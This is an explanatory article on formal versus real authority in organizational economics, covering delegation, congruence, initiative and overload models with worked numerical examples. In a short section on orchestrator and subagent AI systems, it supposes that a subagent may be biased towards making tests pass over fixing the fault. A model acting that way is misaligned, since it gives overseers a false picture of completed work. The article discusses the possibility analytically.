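# Formal and real authority, and the choice between delegating a decision and asking for a report

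## A superior, a better-informed subordinate and a decision

In organizational economics, *formal authority* is the right to make a decision, and *real authority* is effective control over the outcome. Different people often hold the two, because the person with the right to decide frequently knows less about the options than a subordinate. Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this distinction mathematically in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) studied the related choice of whether a superior should delegate a decision to a biased expert or ask him for a report and decide herself. Both models come from the study of firms, but the same choice now arises in AI systems in which one language model gives work to others.

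Suppose a division of a pump company is selling more than it can produce and needs a new plant. The division manager has spent years with the customers and has a fairly exact idea of how much capacity the market can support. The chief executive knows only that the right investment is between $20 million and $100 million. She would ask him, but he prefers large plants because they bring him more staff, more standing in the company and a better next job, and he doesn't pay for the machines that stand idle. Whatever size is best for the company, he would like a plant that costs $10 million more.

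The superior can let her subordinate choose the plant's size and accept his choice, or she can ask him about the market, interpret his answer, and choose the size herself. If he chooses, the plant will fit the market except that it will be $10 million too big. She can avoid that deliberate excess by choosing herself, but then she relies on what he tells her, and he has a reason to distort it.

Firms delegate some decisions and keep others at the centre. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (2009) cites Taggart's finding that decisions on new product lines are often made at a different level of a company from decisions on expanding existing ones. Aghion and Tirole observe that the centre has traditionally kept decisions on long-term investment and advertising, while divisions very often decide on manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment. They use this observation to illustrate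 their theory, not to test it.

### The terms

The *superior* is the party who starts with the right to decide, here the chief executive. The *subordinate* is the better-informed party below her, here the division manager. Economists usually call them "principal" and "agent", which can be confusing when some subordinates are AI agents.

The subordinate's *bias*, b, is the distance between the action he likes best and the action the superior likes best. If the ideal investment for the company is x, the manager's ideal is x + b. In the pump company, b is $10 million. A biased manager may still know the market perfectly and be open about his taste for big plants. In the simplest models, the superior knows b but not x.

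Information is *hard* if the person who receives it can verify it, and *soft* if she cannot. Signed orders from customers are hard information, while the manager's sense that a competitor is about to leave the market is soft. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior can treat soft information only as a suggestion. Even when information is hard, the subordinate chooses what to show, so the manager can present the signed orders and withhold the cancellations.

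*Cheap talk* is a message that takes no money or effort to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. An email in which the manager claims that the market will support a $70 million plant is cheap talk, unlike an audited order book. The chief executive cannot correct for exaggeration by taking $10 million off the figure, because a manager who expected that would name a higher one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that, under standard assumptions, the better-informed party in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies, such as "a mid-sized plant" rather than "$63 million".

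*Delegation* means giving the subordinate formal authority over a decision, so that the superior cannot overrule him. This is stricter than ordinary office usage. If a boss tells a manager "it's your call" on a building contract but can still cancel the contract next week, the boss has not delegated the decision in this sense. The subordinate can remain an employee, since Aghion and Tirole count an employee as having formal authority if his contract gives him an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. A firm can therefore delegate some decisions and keep the rest.

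### Why not write a contract?

The chief executive also seems able to settle the matter in advance. *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* treats a contract as a collection of "if …, then …" statements, in which the "if" may refer to what a subordinate reports. She might write a contract under which the company builds the $80 million plant if the manager reports strong demand, the $30 million plant if he reports weak demand, and so on for every case.

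If she could write all such clauses at no cost and bind herself to honour them, she would gain nothing by delegating. She could promise in advance to answer each report with the choice the manager would have made under delegation, which would leave her no worse off than if she had delegated. She might well do better by rewriting the clauses that hurt her most.

Oliver Hart faced a version of this problem in 1983, when he and Sanford Grossman were trying to say what distinguishes a firm from a contract. Hart (2017) recalls in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that they first thought the difference was authority. However, the standard theory of contracts gave authority no role as long as contracts covered everything. If a buyer and a seller each know something the other does not, the theory implies that the quantity they trade should depend on reports from both of them, and that neither should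 have authority over it.

Hart describes actual contracts as ambiguous, badly worded and silent on important points, so it matters who gets to decide what they leave out. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call the right to make these decisions the *residual right of control* and identify it with ownership. In their simplest example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book, then wants another print run because the book does well. The contract doesn't provide for one, so the owner of the press decides whether to print more.

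Hart's longer example shows why nobody fills the gap beforehand. A power plant sets up next to a coal mine and signs a contract for many years of coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are many possible impurities, and nobody can tell at signing which will matter. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. Coal with a high ash content is cheaper to mine and more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. Both sides could have foreseen that some problem would come up, but they couldn't have written the clause to deal with it.

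The pump company is in much the same position. When the manager took the job, nobody could have listed the plants he might one day propose, with their sites and technologies, let alone said which to build under which conditions. Aghion and Tirole explicitly assume that the parties cannot describe the projects when they sign, so the initial contract specifies only which party has the right to choose among them.

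Grossman and Hart's idea of a right to decide whatever the contract left open carries over, but the rest of their theory works differently. In their model, both parties have the same information when the decision comes up and can bargain at no cost, so they always reach an efficient decision, whoever owns what. Ownership affects how they split the gains, and therefore how much each is willing to invest beforehand. For instance, if the power plant buys the mine, the mine's manager needs permission to try out an idea for running it better. She expects her new employer to take part of the gain in return, so she has less reason to come up with ideas. In the pump company, by contrast, the manager still knows more than the chief executive when the decision comes up, and bargaining won't change that.

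The assumption that contracts are incomplete may matter less than one would expect. In an earlier version of their work, Aghion and Tirole let the parties describe every project in advance without knowing its payoffs. Under weak assumptions, the best complete contract still amounted to giving one party the right to decide, possibly by lottery. This held as long as the subordinate did not respond to money, so the result depends heavily on what the model assumes about pay.

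Aghion and Tirole rule out the obvious remedy for a manager who likes large plants, which is to pay him a share of the profits. They assume that the subordinate is infinitely averse to risk in his income, so he takes a fixed wage and bonuses have no effect on him. Because money does not move him, the two parties also cannot strike a deal later about how to use the right to decide. No actual manager is like this, and Aghion and Tirole say they assume it to keep the exposition simple. They offer an alternative assumption, that no contract can refer to the superior's gain, which leads to the same fixed wage because nobody can then tie pay to that gain. Later in the paper they let the subordinate respond to money and find that the model extends easily.

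The argument requires only that some disagreement remain under the best available pay scheme. That seems realistic for the pump company, because the profits from a plant arrive over decades and depend on many decisions besides its size, and the manager may have moved to another employer before anyone can tell whether it was too big. One can read b as the part of his preference for large plants that his bonus does not offset.

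### Simon and Weber

The separation of formal from real authority draws on two older accounts of authority. The first is the economist Herbert Simon's *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), which contrasts a sales contract with an employment contract. In a sale, the parties agree beforehand on what the seller will deliver, whereas in employment the worker agrees to let the boss choose later. Simon defines a boss as exercising authority over a worker if the worker permits the boss to select which specific things the worker does on the job. The worker accepts the boss's choice only if it falls within a certain set, which Simon calls the worker's "area of acceptance".

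In later economic work, according to Baudry and Tinel's *Authority inside the firm* (2004), authority so defined fills in what the contract leaves blank. They also review a long dispute over whether employers have any authority at all. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer has no more authority over his employee than a customer has over his grocer, since either can only take his business elsewhere. Hart answers that an employee who quits has to leave the employer's assets behind, unlike an independent contractor. Scott Masten added, from case law, that employees have an implied duty to obey reasonable orders and that an employer can recover damages from a disloyal employee. Baudry and Tinel accept both answers and conclude that authority comes in degrees. Aghion and Tirole do not need to settle the dispute, because they study how much the right to decide is worth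 to the person who has it, whether it comes from owning an asset or from an explicit or implicit contract.

Simon's definition leaves that open. Suppose the chief executive keeps the right to choose the size of the plant, the manager proposes $70 million, and she signs because she cannot tell whether $60 million would be better. She has formally selected x, but the manager has in substance made the choice.

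Max Weber, the German sociologist, observed in his account of bureaucracy that officials do not own the buildings, files and equipment they work with, yet may exert substantial control over the whole machinery. He based authority in a bureaucracy on competence as well as legal rules, as Baudry and Tinel note, and the two need not go together. Aghion and Tirole start from Weber and attribute the gap between formal authority and actual control to unequal information. A superior with formal authority can always reverse her subordinate's decision, but she will refrain if he is much better informed and his aims are not too far from hers, because overruling him would risk a worse result. They call it *rubber-stamping* when she approves a proposal without the information she would need to judge it. This can happen at several levels of one company. Shareholders have limited control over the board,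 the top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

### Orchestrators and subagents

Many AI systems now have the same structure. One language model, the *orchestrator*, divides a task into parts and assigns them to *subagents*, each of which is a separate running instance of a model (often the same model) with its own instructions. Suppose the task is to speed up a slow piece of software. A subagent reads forty files of database code and tries several changes, and ends up knowing far more about that code than the orchestrator, which receives only what the subagent sends back. The orchestrator, or the person who configured it, can let the subagent make the change itself, or can restrict it to a report and choose the change afterwards. Test results that the orchestrator can reproduce are hard information, while the subagent's assessment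 that a cleaner redesign would take too long is soft. A subagent has no career to protect, but its training may still have given it a consistent bias, for instance towards changes that make the tests pass over changes that repair the fault. Such a bias would play the same part in the economic models as the manager's preference for large plants. Experiments are needed to establish whether subagents have such biases and how large they are. Formal authority is easier to locate than it is in a firm, because it depends on which actions the software lets the subagent take without approval. The person who set the task usually knows less about the work than the orchestrator does, and faces the same choice between delegating to the orchestrator and asking it for a report.

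## Formal authority and real authority

Unlike the pump company's division manager, who already knew the market, neither the superior nor the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model starts out knowing which options are good. Both have to work to find out, and how hard each works depends on who will decide. Delegation therefore affects how much they know when the decision comes up, as well as who makes it.

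### Projects that look alike

The company can carry out one project or none. It has at least three candidates, such as plants at different sites with different technologies, and at first neither party can tell them apart. Each project would bring the superior some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, which might be perks, new skills, a chance to show his ability or easier work in carrying it out. Doing nothing brings both zero. The best project for the superior would earn her B, and the best project for the subordinate would be worth v to him. Both know B and v, but not which projects would yield them.

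Each party would also lose heavily from at least one of the projects, so picking one at random is worse than having no project. Suppose there are five possible plants. One would earn the company $10 million, one would break even, and the other three would lose $20 million each. Picking a plant at random would lose the company $10 million on average.

Aghion and Tirole use *congruence* to measure the disagreement, because these projects, unlike plant sizes, do not lie along a scale on which a distance b could be measured. The superior expects αB from the subordinate's favourite project, where α is above 0 and at most 1, and the subordinate expects βv from hers. With α = 0.5, his favourite plant would earn the company $5 million on average, half of what the best plant would earn. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, each party benefits from just one of them, and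 α and β both equal the probability that they benefit from the same one.

The superior chooses an effort E, and the subordinate chooses an effort e, his *initiative*. Each person's effort is the probability that he learns the payoffs of all the projects; otherwise he learns nothing. Effort lowers the superior's utility by g_P(E) and the subordinate's by g_A(e), where P and A stand for "principal" and "agent". The first bit of effort lowers utility by almost nothing, but each further step lowers it by more than the last, and the loss is too large for either of them to choose certainty.

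A contract first gives one party the right to decide. Both parties then investigate without seeing each other's results. The party without the right chooses how much to tell the other, who then picks a project or none. Aghion and Tirole also consider a superior who investigates only after receiving a proposal, and they get essentially the same results.

### Why an uninformed superior approves

Suppose the superior has kept the right to decide but has learned nothing from her investigation, and the manager proposes a particular plant. If she rejects it, she can build nothing, which earns the company zero, or pick another plant blindly, which loses money on average. If she approves it, the company can expect to earn αB, or $5 million. She therefore rubber-stamps the proposal, and the manager has real authority even though she has formal authority.

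She can rely on the manager this far because he would also lose from an uninformed choice. If he had learned nothing, he would admit it and recommend building nothing, so she can infer from a proposal that he knows the payoffs.

Whether his information is hard or soft makes little difference at this point, because either way she doesn't know which plant would earn more. For hard information, Aghion and Tirole assume that his favourite always earns her something, so she never has a reason to refuse it.

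Without that assumption, the superior has some power even when she knows nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would lose her money. If information is hard, she can refuse to approve any proposal until the subordinate proves that it is not the loss-making project. Her formal authority lets her extract this fact from him, but she still cannot choose among the remaining projects.

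When the superior keeps formal authority and has learned the payoffs, she picks her own favourite project and doesn't need the subordinate's information or recommendation. Delegation reverses their positions. A subordinate who knows the payoffs picks his own favourite, and one who has learned nothing accepts whatever project an informed superior suggests.

| Who has learned the payoffs | Probability | Project if the superior decides | Project if the subordinate decides |
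|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Ee | Her favourite | His favourite |
| Only the superior | E(1 − e) | Her favourite | Her favourite |
| Only the subordinate | (1 − E)e | His favourite | His favourite |
| Neither | (1 − E)(1 − e) | None | None |

If both parties' efforts are held fixed, the right to decide changes the outcome only when both have learned the payoffs. When only one has learned them, that person's preferred option is chosen no matter who holds the right.

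### Control against initiative

The cases in the table give each party's expected payoff. If the superior decides, she gets U_P and the subordinate gets U_A:

U_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

U_A = Eβv + (1 − E)ev − g_A(e)

If the subordinate decides, the payoffs are:

U_P = eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E)

U_A = ev + (1 − e)Eβv − g_A(e)

If both efforts stayed the same, delegation could only hurt the superior. She would lose Ee(1 − α)B, the chance that both know the payoffs times what she gives up when the subordinate gets his favourite. He would gain Ee(1 − β)v.

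Efforts do not stay the same, however. Each party raises effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it brings in. Writing g′ for the cost of a little more effort, the conditions when the superior decides are:

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)v = g_A′(e)

If the superior learns the payoffs, she gets B. If she doesn't, she relies on a proposal from the subordinate, which comes with probability e and gives her αB. Learning the payoffs therefore gains her (1 − αe)B on average, so she investigates less when the subordinate is more diligent or when his aims are closer to hers. His knowledge is useful to him only if she has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E, so the more she investigates, the more likely his work is to be wasted.

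When the subordinate decides, the conditions become:

(1 − e)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − βE)v = g_A′(e)

Now the superior's knowledge is useful only if the subordinate has learned nothing, so she has less to gain from investigating. He has more to gain, because she can no longer overrule him. The harder he works, the less reason she has to investigate, which in turn gives him more reason to work. Aghion and Tirole assume that these reactions settle at a single stable point. At that point, e is higher and E is lower than when the superior decides.

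In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a superior who delegates suffers a loss of control. She gives up the right to overrule an informed subordinate, and because she investigates less, she also gets her way less often when he has learned nothing. In return, he is more likely to find a worthwhile project. They note that, according to the business historian Alfred Chandler (1962), Du Pont and General Motors officially gave the same reason for handing responsibility to their divisions. An official reason is weak evidence of the real one, since few companies would admit that head office no longer knew what its divisions were doing.

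The same trade-off arises when the alternative to a human decision-maker is an AI. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans consider a principal who can give a decision to a human or to an AI whose choices are closer to what she wants. If she needs the human to put effort into learning the payoffs, she is more likely to give him the authority and to spend less on making the AI reliable, and she may even adopt a biased AI.

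### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, not Aghion and Tirole's. Let B = v = 1, and let investigation cost the superior E² and the subordinate e²/2, so that a given chance of learning the payoffs costs her twice as much as it costs him. The marginal costs are then 2E and e.

Suppose α = β = 0.5 and the superior decides. The two conditions are 1 − 0.5e = 2E and 1 − E = e, which give E = 1/3 and e = 2/3. Her payoff is 1/3 + (2/3)(2/3)(0.5) − 1/9 = 0.444. If she delegates, the conditions are 1 − e = 2E and 1 − 0.5E = e. The only solution is E = 0 and e = 1, so the subordinate always learns the payoffs and the superior does not investigate. She gets half of B, or 0.500, so she should delegate.

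With α = β = 0.3, the same steps give her 0.346 if she keeps authority and 0.300 if she delegates, so she should now keep it.

| α = β | Who decides | E | e | Superior's payoff | Subordinate's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Superior | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.389 |
| 0.5 | Subordinate | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | Superior | 0.412 | 0.588 | 0.346 | 0.297 |
| 0.3 | Subordinate | 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 |

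At α = 0.5, the superior gains from delegating because she no longer has to investigate. Not counting her effort, the projects are worth 0.556 to her when she decides and 0.500 when the subordinate decides. But when she decides, her effort to investigate lowers her payoff by 0.111.

She cannot save this effort just by keeping the right to decide and promising not to investigate, because she would have a reason to break the promise. If the subordinate believed her, he would choose e = 1 and she would get the same 0.500. But once he had done the work, her best choice would be to break the promise and set E = 1/4, which would give her about 0.563. A subordinate who foresees this will work less, and they end up back at 0.444. Delegation solves the problem because he can ignore whatever she finds out, so she has no reason to look. Aghion and Tirole make the same point in general terms when they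 write that transferring formal authority "credibly increases" the subordinate's initiative. A superior who keeps the right can also hold back from investigating because she is overloaded, the decision is urgent or she wants a reputation for restraint.

The subordinate reaches certainty in this example only because the cost function is so simple. With a cost of e²/2, the marginal cost of effort rises to 1 at certainty, which equals its marginal benefit to him. Aghion and Tirole rule this out by letting the marginal cost grow without limit as e approaches 1. The superior's better choice also depends on the cost function. If the subordinate's cost is e² instead of e²/2 and α = β = 0.5, he chooses e = 0.43 under delegation. The superior then gets 0.296 by delegating and 0.327 by keeping authority, so keeping authority is now better than delegating.

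### What tips the choice

In *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms*, Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen (2014) state the result as a cut-off in congruence. The superior should keep formal authority below the cut-off and delegate above it. The cut-off is about 0.38 in the worked example, and it rises to about 0.70 when effort is harder for the subordinate.

The effect of the superior's stake, B, is less clear, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that it could go either way. If B rises, she loses more from a bad choice by the subordinate, which is a reason to keep control. But a larger B also makes her investigate more when she has control, which discourages him from investigating.

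The model does give a definite prediction for β, the subordinate's share when the superior's favourite goes ahead. A higher β strengthens the case for the superior keeping the decision. If she decides, β has no effect on her payoff, since it appears in neither effort condition. If the subordinate decides, a higher β leads him to make less effort, because he loses less by falling back on her suggestion.

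How much the superior already knows also matters. Suppose that, instead of having to work for her information, she knows the payoffs from experience with a fixed probability E. Under delegation, the more effort the subordinate makes, the more likely he is to replace her suggestion, worth EB to her on average, with his favourite, worth αB. If E is greater than α, she would rather he learned nothing, and she might as well keep the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect firms to keep control over their "core competencies", the activities they know best. They also expect decentralization to be more likely for innovative changes than for imitative ones, where head office can learn from other firms' experience. They cite some evidence for this but describe it as weak.

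Projects that head office decides on take more of the superior's time and attention than delegated projects do, and their monetary returns do not reflect this difference. Aghion and Tirole therefore recommend that projects under head office's control face a higher hurdle rate, which is the minimum expected return required for approval. A project that would earn 12% under close supervision may be a worse use of the company's resources than one that would earn 11% without it.

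### Authority as part of the job

A second reason to delegate, which would apply even if effort never changed, is that people like to make certain decisions themselves. An employer who dictated her employees' clothes, hair and life outside work would get little extra effort from them and might find it hard to hire anyone. Leaving such choices to employees makes the job more attractive, so she can pay a lower wage or take back authority over something she cares about more.

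Aghion and Tirole work out which decisions she should give up. They consider a job with many separate decisions, each with its own values of B, v, α and β, and a subordinate who will take the job only if it offers him enough in total. For each decision, the superior should compare two quantities:

She keeps the decision if B(1 − α) > μv(1 − β).

She delegates it if B(1 − α) < μv(1 − β).

She loses B(1 − α) when he gets his favourite instead of hers, and he gains v(1 − β). The number μ is the same for every decision. It is the profit she would give up to make the whole job worth one more unit to him, so it is high when good subordinates are hard to attract.

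This example uses invented values for two decisions. For the new plant, B = 10, α = 0.5, v = 2 and β = 0.5, so the superior would lose 5 and the manager would gain 1 from delegation. For the choice of the manager's assistant, B = 1, α = 0.8, v = 1 and β = 0.2, so she would lose 0.2 and he would gain 0.8. If μ = 1, she should make the plant decision herself and let him choose his assistant.

Authority matters only when both parties have learned the payoffs. This happens with probability Ee, which multiplies both her loss and his gain from delegation, so effort does not appear in the rule. If both learn the payoffs of the plants a quarter of the time, delegating that decision lowers her expected payoff by 1.25 and raises his by 0.25. If both learn them half as often, both figures halve and the comparison does not change.

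This cancellation depends on holding efforts fixed. Aghion and Tirole ignore delegation's effect on effort here to isolate its effect on the subordinate's willingness to take the job. This simplification seems harmless for decisions about clothing, but for the plant it leaves out whether the manager will study the market, so the superior would need to consider both effects.

The two reasons for delegating also have different observable implications. A change in how easily head office can get information should shift decisions up or down the hierarchy if firms delegate to encourage initiative, but should have no direct effect if they delegate only to make jobs attractive. Both reasons imply that employees will more readily leave decisions to managers they trust. Aghion and Tirole add that contracts or the law should protect employees from orders they find offensive, such as to cover up a scandal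 or pollute a river. In the model, β is very low for such orders, and the subordinate gains a great deal from the right to refuse.

### When interference does not reduce initiative

The case for delegating to encourage initiative depends on the premise that the subordinate works less when the superior gets more involved. Aghion and Tirole call this feature crucial. If he worked harder instead, she would have no reason to limit her involvement to encourage his effort.

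Closer checking does improve behaviour in some well-known settings. In economists' models of monitoring, everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, such as a borrower pretending to be unable to repay, a taxpayer cheating or a manager embezzling. If the superior checks more often, the subordinate is more likely to be caught, so he behaves better. Rantakari (2010) observes in *Employee Initiative and Managerial Control* that this older view of management had no role for allocating authority, because the manager already knew what the employee should do.

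In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows in advance which project is right, so the superior can check the subordinate's choice only by finding the answer herself, and then his work is wasted. Other tasks can be checked against a standard, and one job can include both kinds. A manager will probably pad his expenses less if the chief executive audits them more often, but he may stop studying possible plants if she commissions her own study of every one.

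A referee pointed out that delegation could lower effort even in this setting. Suppose the subordinate knows, without investigating, of a pet project that he would enjoy but that would lose the superior money. He can't get it approved if she has the right to decide, but if he has the right, he can always fall back on it, so he has less reason to look for anything better. In the worked example with α = β = 0.5, his effort is 0.67 when the superior decides. It drops to 0.40 when he has the right to decide and a pet project worth 0.6 to him. In the other 60% of cases, he falls back on the pet project and the superior loses money.

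Aghion and Tirole reply that a well-designed contract would prevent this. If both parties know about the pet project beforehand, the contract can exclude it. If they learn its payoffs only later, the contract can give the superior a veto in that situation. Delegation then raises effort again. The reply works, but the rest of the model assumes that the parties cannot describe projects when they sign, and here they must be able to identify at least one or specify when the veto applies. Where they can't, delegating to a subordinate with an easy fallback may reduce initiative.

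Rantakari questions the premise more directly. In his model, the manager and the employee each try to develop an idea, and the company can use only one. By working harder, either can produce an idea worth more to the company, the employee or both. When the manager is hardly involved, the employee pursues his pet projects because she has no better idea to replace them. When she becomes somewhat more involved, he works harder because he has to offer something more attractive than her own idea. If she becomes very involved, he gives up because his idea is unlikely to be chosen. The company does worst in between, when the manager is involved enough to discourage the employee but not enough to have strong ideas herself.

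In Rantakari's model, unlike Aghion and Tirole's, the employee can improve on what the manager has found. In Aghion and Tirole's model, once the superior knows her favourite project, the subordinate cannot produce a better one. Rantakari finds that formal delegation is never optimal as long as the employee is at least as efficient as the manager at generating ideas. An employee with the right to decide would work only on ideas that he finds rewarding. The manager gets the most initiative by keeping formal authority and taking a limited part. The published version, Rantakari (2012), keeps this result. Rantakari also warns that an employee whose ideas are mostly approved may have less real authority than it appears, because he may have shaped them to please the manager.

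Interference can also help the subordinate by saving him from his mistakes. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) models an employee who looks for an idea and a manager who can then investigate its value to each of them. Both would go ahead with an unexamined idea, so her findings change the outcome only when they lead to its rejection. Suppose a design has a 60% chance of being worth 3 to each of them and a 40% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost each of them 2. An unexamined design is worth 1 to the employee on average. If he can count on the manager to catch the flaw, a design is worth 1.8 on average, so he has more reason to look for one.

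Delegating a decision to an employee can make him work less because it makes his manager investigate less. He might use her findings to drop designs that would be profitable for the company, so she has less reason to search for flaws. When their interests partly agree and the manager's cost of investigation is quadratic, Orzach and Quist find that the employee works harder under her authority if her decisions suit him better than his would suit her. If she tends to reject work that he rightly values, for instance to cut costs, her authority discourages him, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

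The motivating example is Apple under Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. Yet Apple's designers often described his interventions as motivating. The anecdote comes from accounts of one unusual company, so it shows at most that such a case can exist. It also fits the monitoring models poorly, because nobody had a description of the right box to check the designers' work against.

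The choice to delegate may also depend on when the subordinate exerts effort. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate works to find a project, but many subordinates also have to carry it out. In *Delegation and incentives*, Bester and Krähmer (2008) study effort that the subordinate makes after the project is chosen, and that depends on both his pay and the project. They find that this makes the superior less likely to delegate, and that she should never delegate if limited liability prevents her from making him pay for a poor result.

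These models suggest that delegation encourages initiative mainly when the manager's knowledge makes the employee's redundant. That condition is hard to judge from firms that have chosen to delegate. In Orzach and Quist's model, the manager hands over a decision only when doing so makes the employee work harder, and she involves herself most when delegation would have made him work less. If actual managers choose this way, employees will work harder where companies have delegated, but delegating could still reduce effort at companies that have kept control.

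## Control without the right to decide, and rights that can be taken back

A subordinate has real authority whenever he knows the payoffs and his superior doesn't, so anything that discourages her from investigating gives him more of it. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who cannot safely delegate, perhaps because the subordinate might occasionally make a disastrous choice. They ask how she can encourage his initiative while keeping the right to decide.

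### Overload

She can take on more subordinates. Her time is limited, so investigating one more project is harder for her when she is already investigating several others. Suppose, in the earlier worked example with α = β = 0.5, that her subordinates have unrelated tasks and that her cost of effort is the square of her total effort across all of them.

| Subordinates | Her chance of learning each one's payoffs, E | Each subordinate's chance, e | Chance that he has real authority, (1 − E)e | Her payoff per subordinate |
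|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.143 | 0.857 | 0.735 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 0.933 | 0.871 | 0.484 |

With four subordinates, she gets nearly the 0.500 that delegation would give her, and she still has the right to decide. The last column does not include the fixed cost of employing each person, which limits how many she wants.

Aghion and Tirole call a firm overloaded if adding one more subordinate would reduce its profit, assuming everyone already there behaved as before. They find that the best organization is always overloaded. Suppose the chief executive of the pump company runs five divisions and could add a sixth. It would bring in $3 million a year after its fixed costs but take up attention worth $4 million, so it seems to lose $1 million. But she would also look less closely at the other five divisions. Their managers would worry less about being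 overruled, and so would find projects worth another $1.5 million. She should therefore add the sixth division, for a net gain of $0.5 million. She should keep adding divisions until the apparent loss on the last one equals the value of the extra initiative it brings from the others, which leaves the firm overloaded.

Since the last division loses money on its own, the superior would do better to leave it out and play golf instead, but only if her managers believed that she would stay on the course. Aghion and Tirole point out that they wouldn't believe it. When a doubtful proposal arrives, she will give up an afternoon's golf if checking the proposal is worth more to her, and her cost of effort already includes the lost leisure. An overloaded superior makes the same comparison, but she could put the afternoon to better use in another division, so her managers can count on her to leave the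 proposal alone.

The same reasoning applies to growth. A superior gets better at monitoring her subordinates as she gains experience with them, so slow growth may stifle their initiative, while rapid hiring keeps her too busy to interfere.

All this depends on the premise that interference reduces effort. If employees work harder when their manager is somewhat involved, as they can in Rantakari's model and in Orzach and Quist's, overloading her may only make things worse. Aghion and Tirole also assume that she divides her attention evenly. If she didn't, she might watch a few subordinates so closely that they show no initiative, and ignore the rest.

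Managers in the United States seem to have more people to supervise. Gallup puts the average number of people reporting to a manager at 12.1 in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024. But the median is still five or six, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager, so a few very large teams account for the rise. These figures give little reason to think the typical manager has become too busy to check proposals.

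### Urgency, shared profits and bonuses

A superior also checks less when a decision is urgent. Suppose the manager proposes a new pump, which will sell until a competitor brings out a better one. The chief executive can approve it at once or hold it back while she investigates. With α = 0.5, each month of delay costs her half of what the best pump would earn in a month, while learning the payoffs would double her profit for the rest of the product's life. If her chance of learning them is 10% in the first month and lower afterwards, she should investigate only if the product will sell for more than ten months, and otherwise approve it at once.

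Similarly, directors who first get involved when the annual report arrives, and outside examiners who wait for the finished thesis, usually have to approve what they are given. A subordinate could exploit this by holding back a proposal his superior would dislike until she has little time to examine it, although she might learn to be suspicious of late proposals. Aghion and Tirole mention this possibility without modelling it.

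Having several superiors can either increase or reduce a subordinate's real authority. If two partners share the profit equally, each gains only half as much from investigating, and each may hope that the other will do it. In the worked example, the chance that at least one of them learns the payoffs is 0.25, compared with 0.33 for a single superior, and the subordinate's effort rises from 0.67 to 0.75. But if each partner can easily reach a 20% chance of success and cannot go beyond it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%, compared with 20% for a single superior, and the subordinate has less real authority than he would have under one.

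If the superiors also want different things and each can veto the subordinate's proposal, it is more likely to fail, and each superior has more reason to investigate instead of relying on the others. If not every superior has a veto, the subordinate may be able to play them off against each other.

A firm that can measure performance well can pay the subordinate for it, and paying him this way also increases his real authority. He works harder because a good project now brings him money as well as his private benefit. The superior investigates less because she has to share the profit. In the worked example, suppose he gets a bonus of 0.2 whenever she earns the full B, and values it at 0.2. His effort rises from 0.67 to 0.85, and hers falls from 0.33 to 0.23. But her payoff falls from 0.444 to 0.392 because this bonus costs her more than it brings in. A large enough bonus would lead him to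 recommend her favourite project every time, so his real authority would do her no harm.

Aghion and Tirole use this argument to explain how General Electric operated in the 1980s. Head office gave its mature businesses little attention and ran them through budgets and bonuses, but it was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. This fits poorly with their other prediction, that head office keeps control of the activities it knows best, since it presumably knew the mature businesses well. The theory is consistent with either pattern, so testing it would require measuring separately what head office knows and how well it can judge results.

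### What the subordinate tells his superior

Keeping the right to decide also affects how much help the superior gets with her investigation. If the manager already knows which few plants are worth considering and tells the chief executive, she can investigate more easily and is more likely to learn the payoffs.

If she learns the payoffs, he can expect βv from her favourite. If she doesn't, he gets v whenever he has learned them himself, or ev on average. A small increase in her chance of learning them therefore changes his expected payoff in proportion to (β − e)v, so he helps her only if β is greater than e.

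In the worked example with α = β = 0.5, his chance of learning the payoffs is 0.67, so he keeps quiet. If his cost of effort is e² instead of e²/2, his chance falls to 0.29, so he depends on her to find a project and is glad to help. If congruence also falls to 0.2, his chance is 0.26 and he has reason to keep quiet again. Aghion and Tirole show that he always keeps quiet when congruence is low enough, because e does not fall towards zero as congruence does.

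A subordinate with formal authority does not have this worry, because he uses his superior's knowledge only when he has learned nothing himself, and then it can only help him. When telling her takes no effort, delegation therefore produces at least as much communication as when she keeps that authority. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would hold if he cared about money. He might then hide that their interests coincide, so that she would pay him to choose a project he wanted anyway.

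The comparison can also reverse if congruence is high and communication takes effort. Let β be 0.9, and suppose writing a briefing takes the manager effort equivalent to 0.02v and raises his superior's chance of learning the payoffs by ten percentage points. If she has the right to decide and e is 0.6, the briefing is worth about 0.03v to him, so he writes it. If he has the right, he works harder. With e at 0.95, he would need her knowledge only one time in twenty, and the briefing would be worth less than 0.005v to him. He would not write it, and she would learn less than if she had kept the right to decide.

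### Decisions on loan

A superior who expects to deal with many subordinates can also encourage initiative by building a reputation for restraint. In Aghion and Tirole's sketch, she overrules a subordinate only if his project would lose money, and lets it go ahead if it would earn less than the one she prefers. She knows of a better project when she approves his, so she isn't rubber-stamping. If she had only one decision to make, she would overrule him whenever she knew of a better project.

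This kind of restraint makes real authority hard to measure. If a count shows that head office rarely overrules its divisions, their managers might have real authority, or they might propose only what they expect head office to accept.

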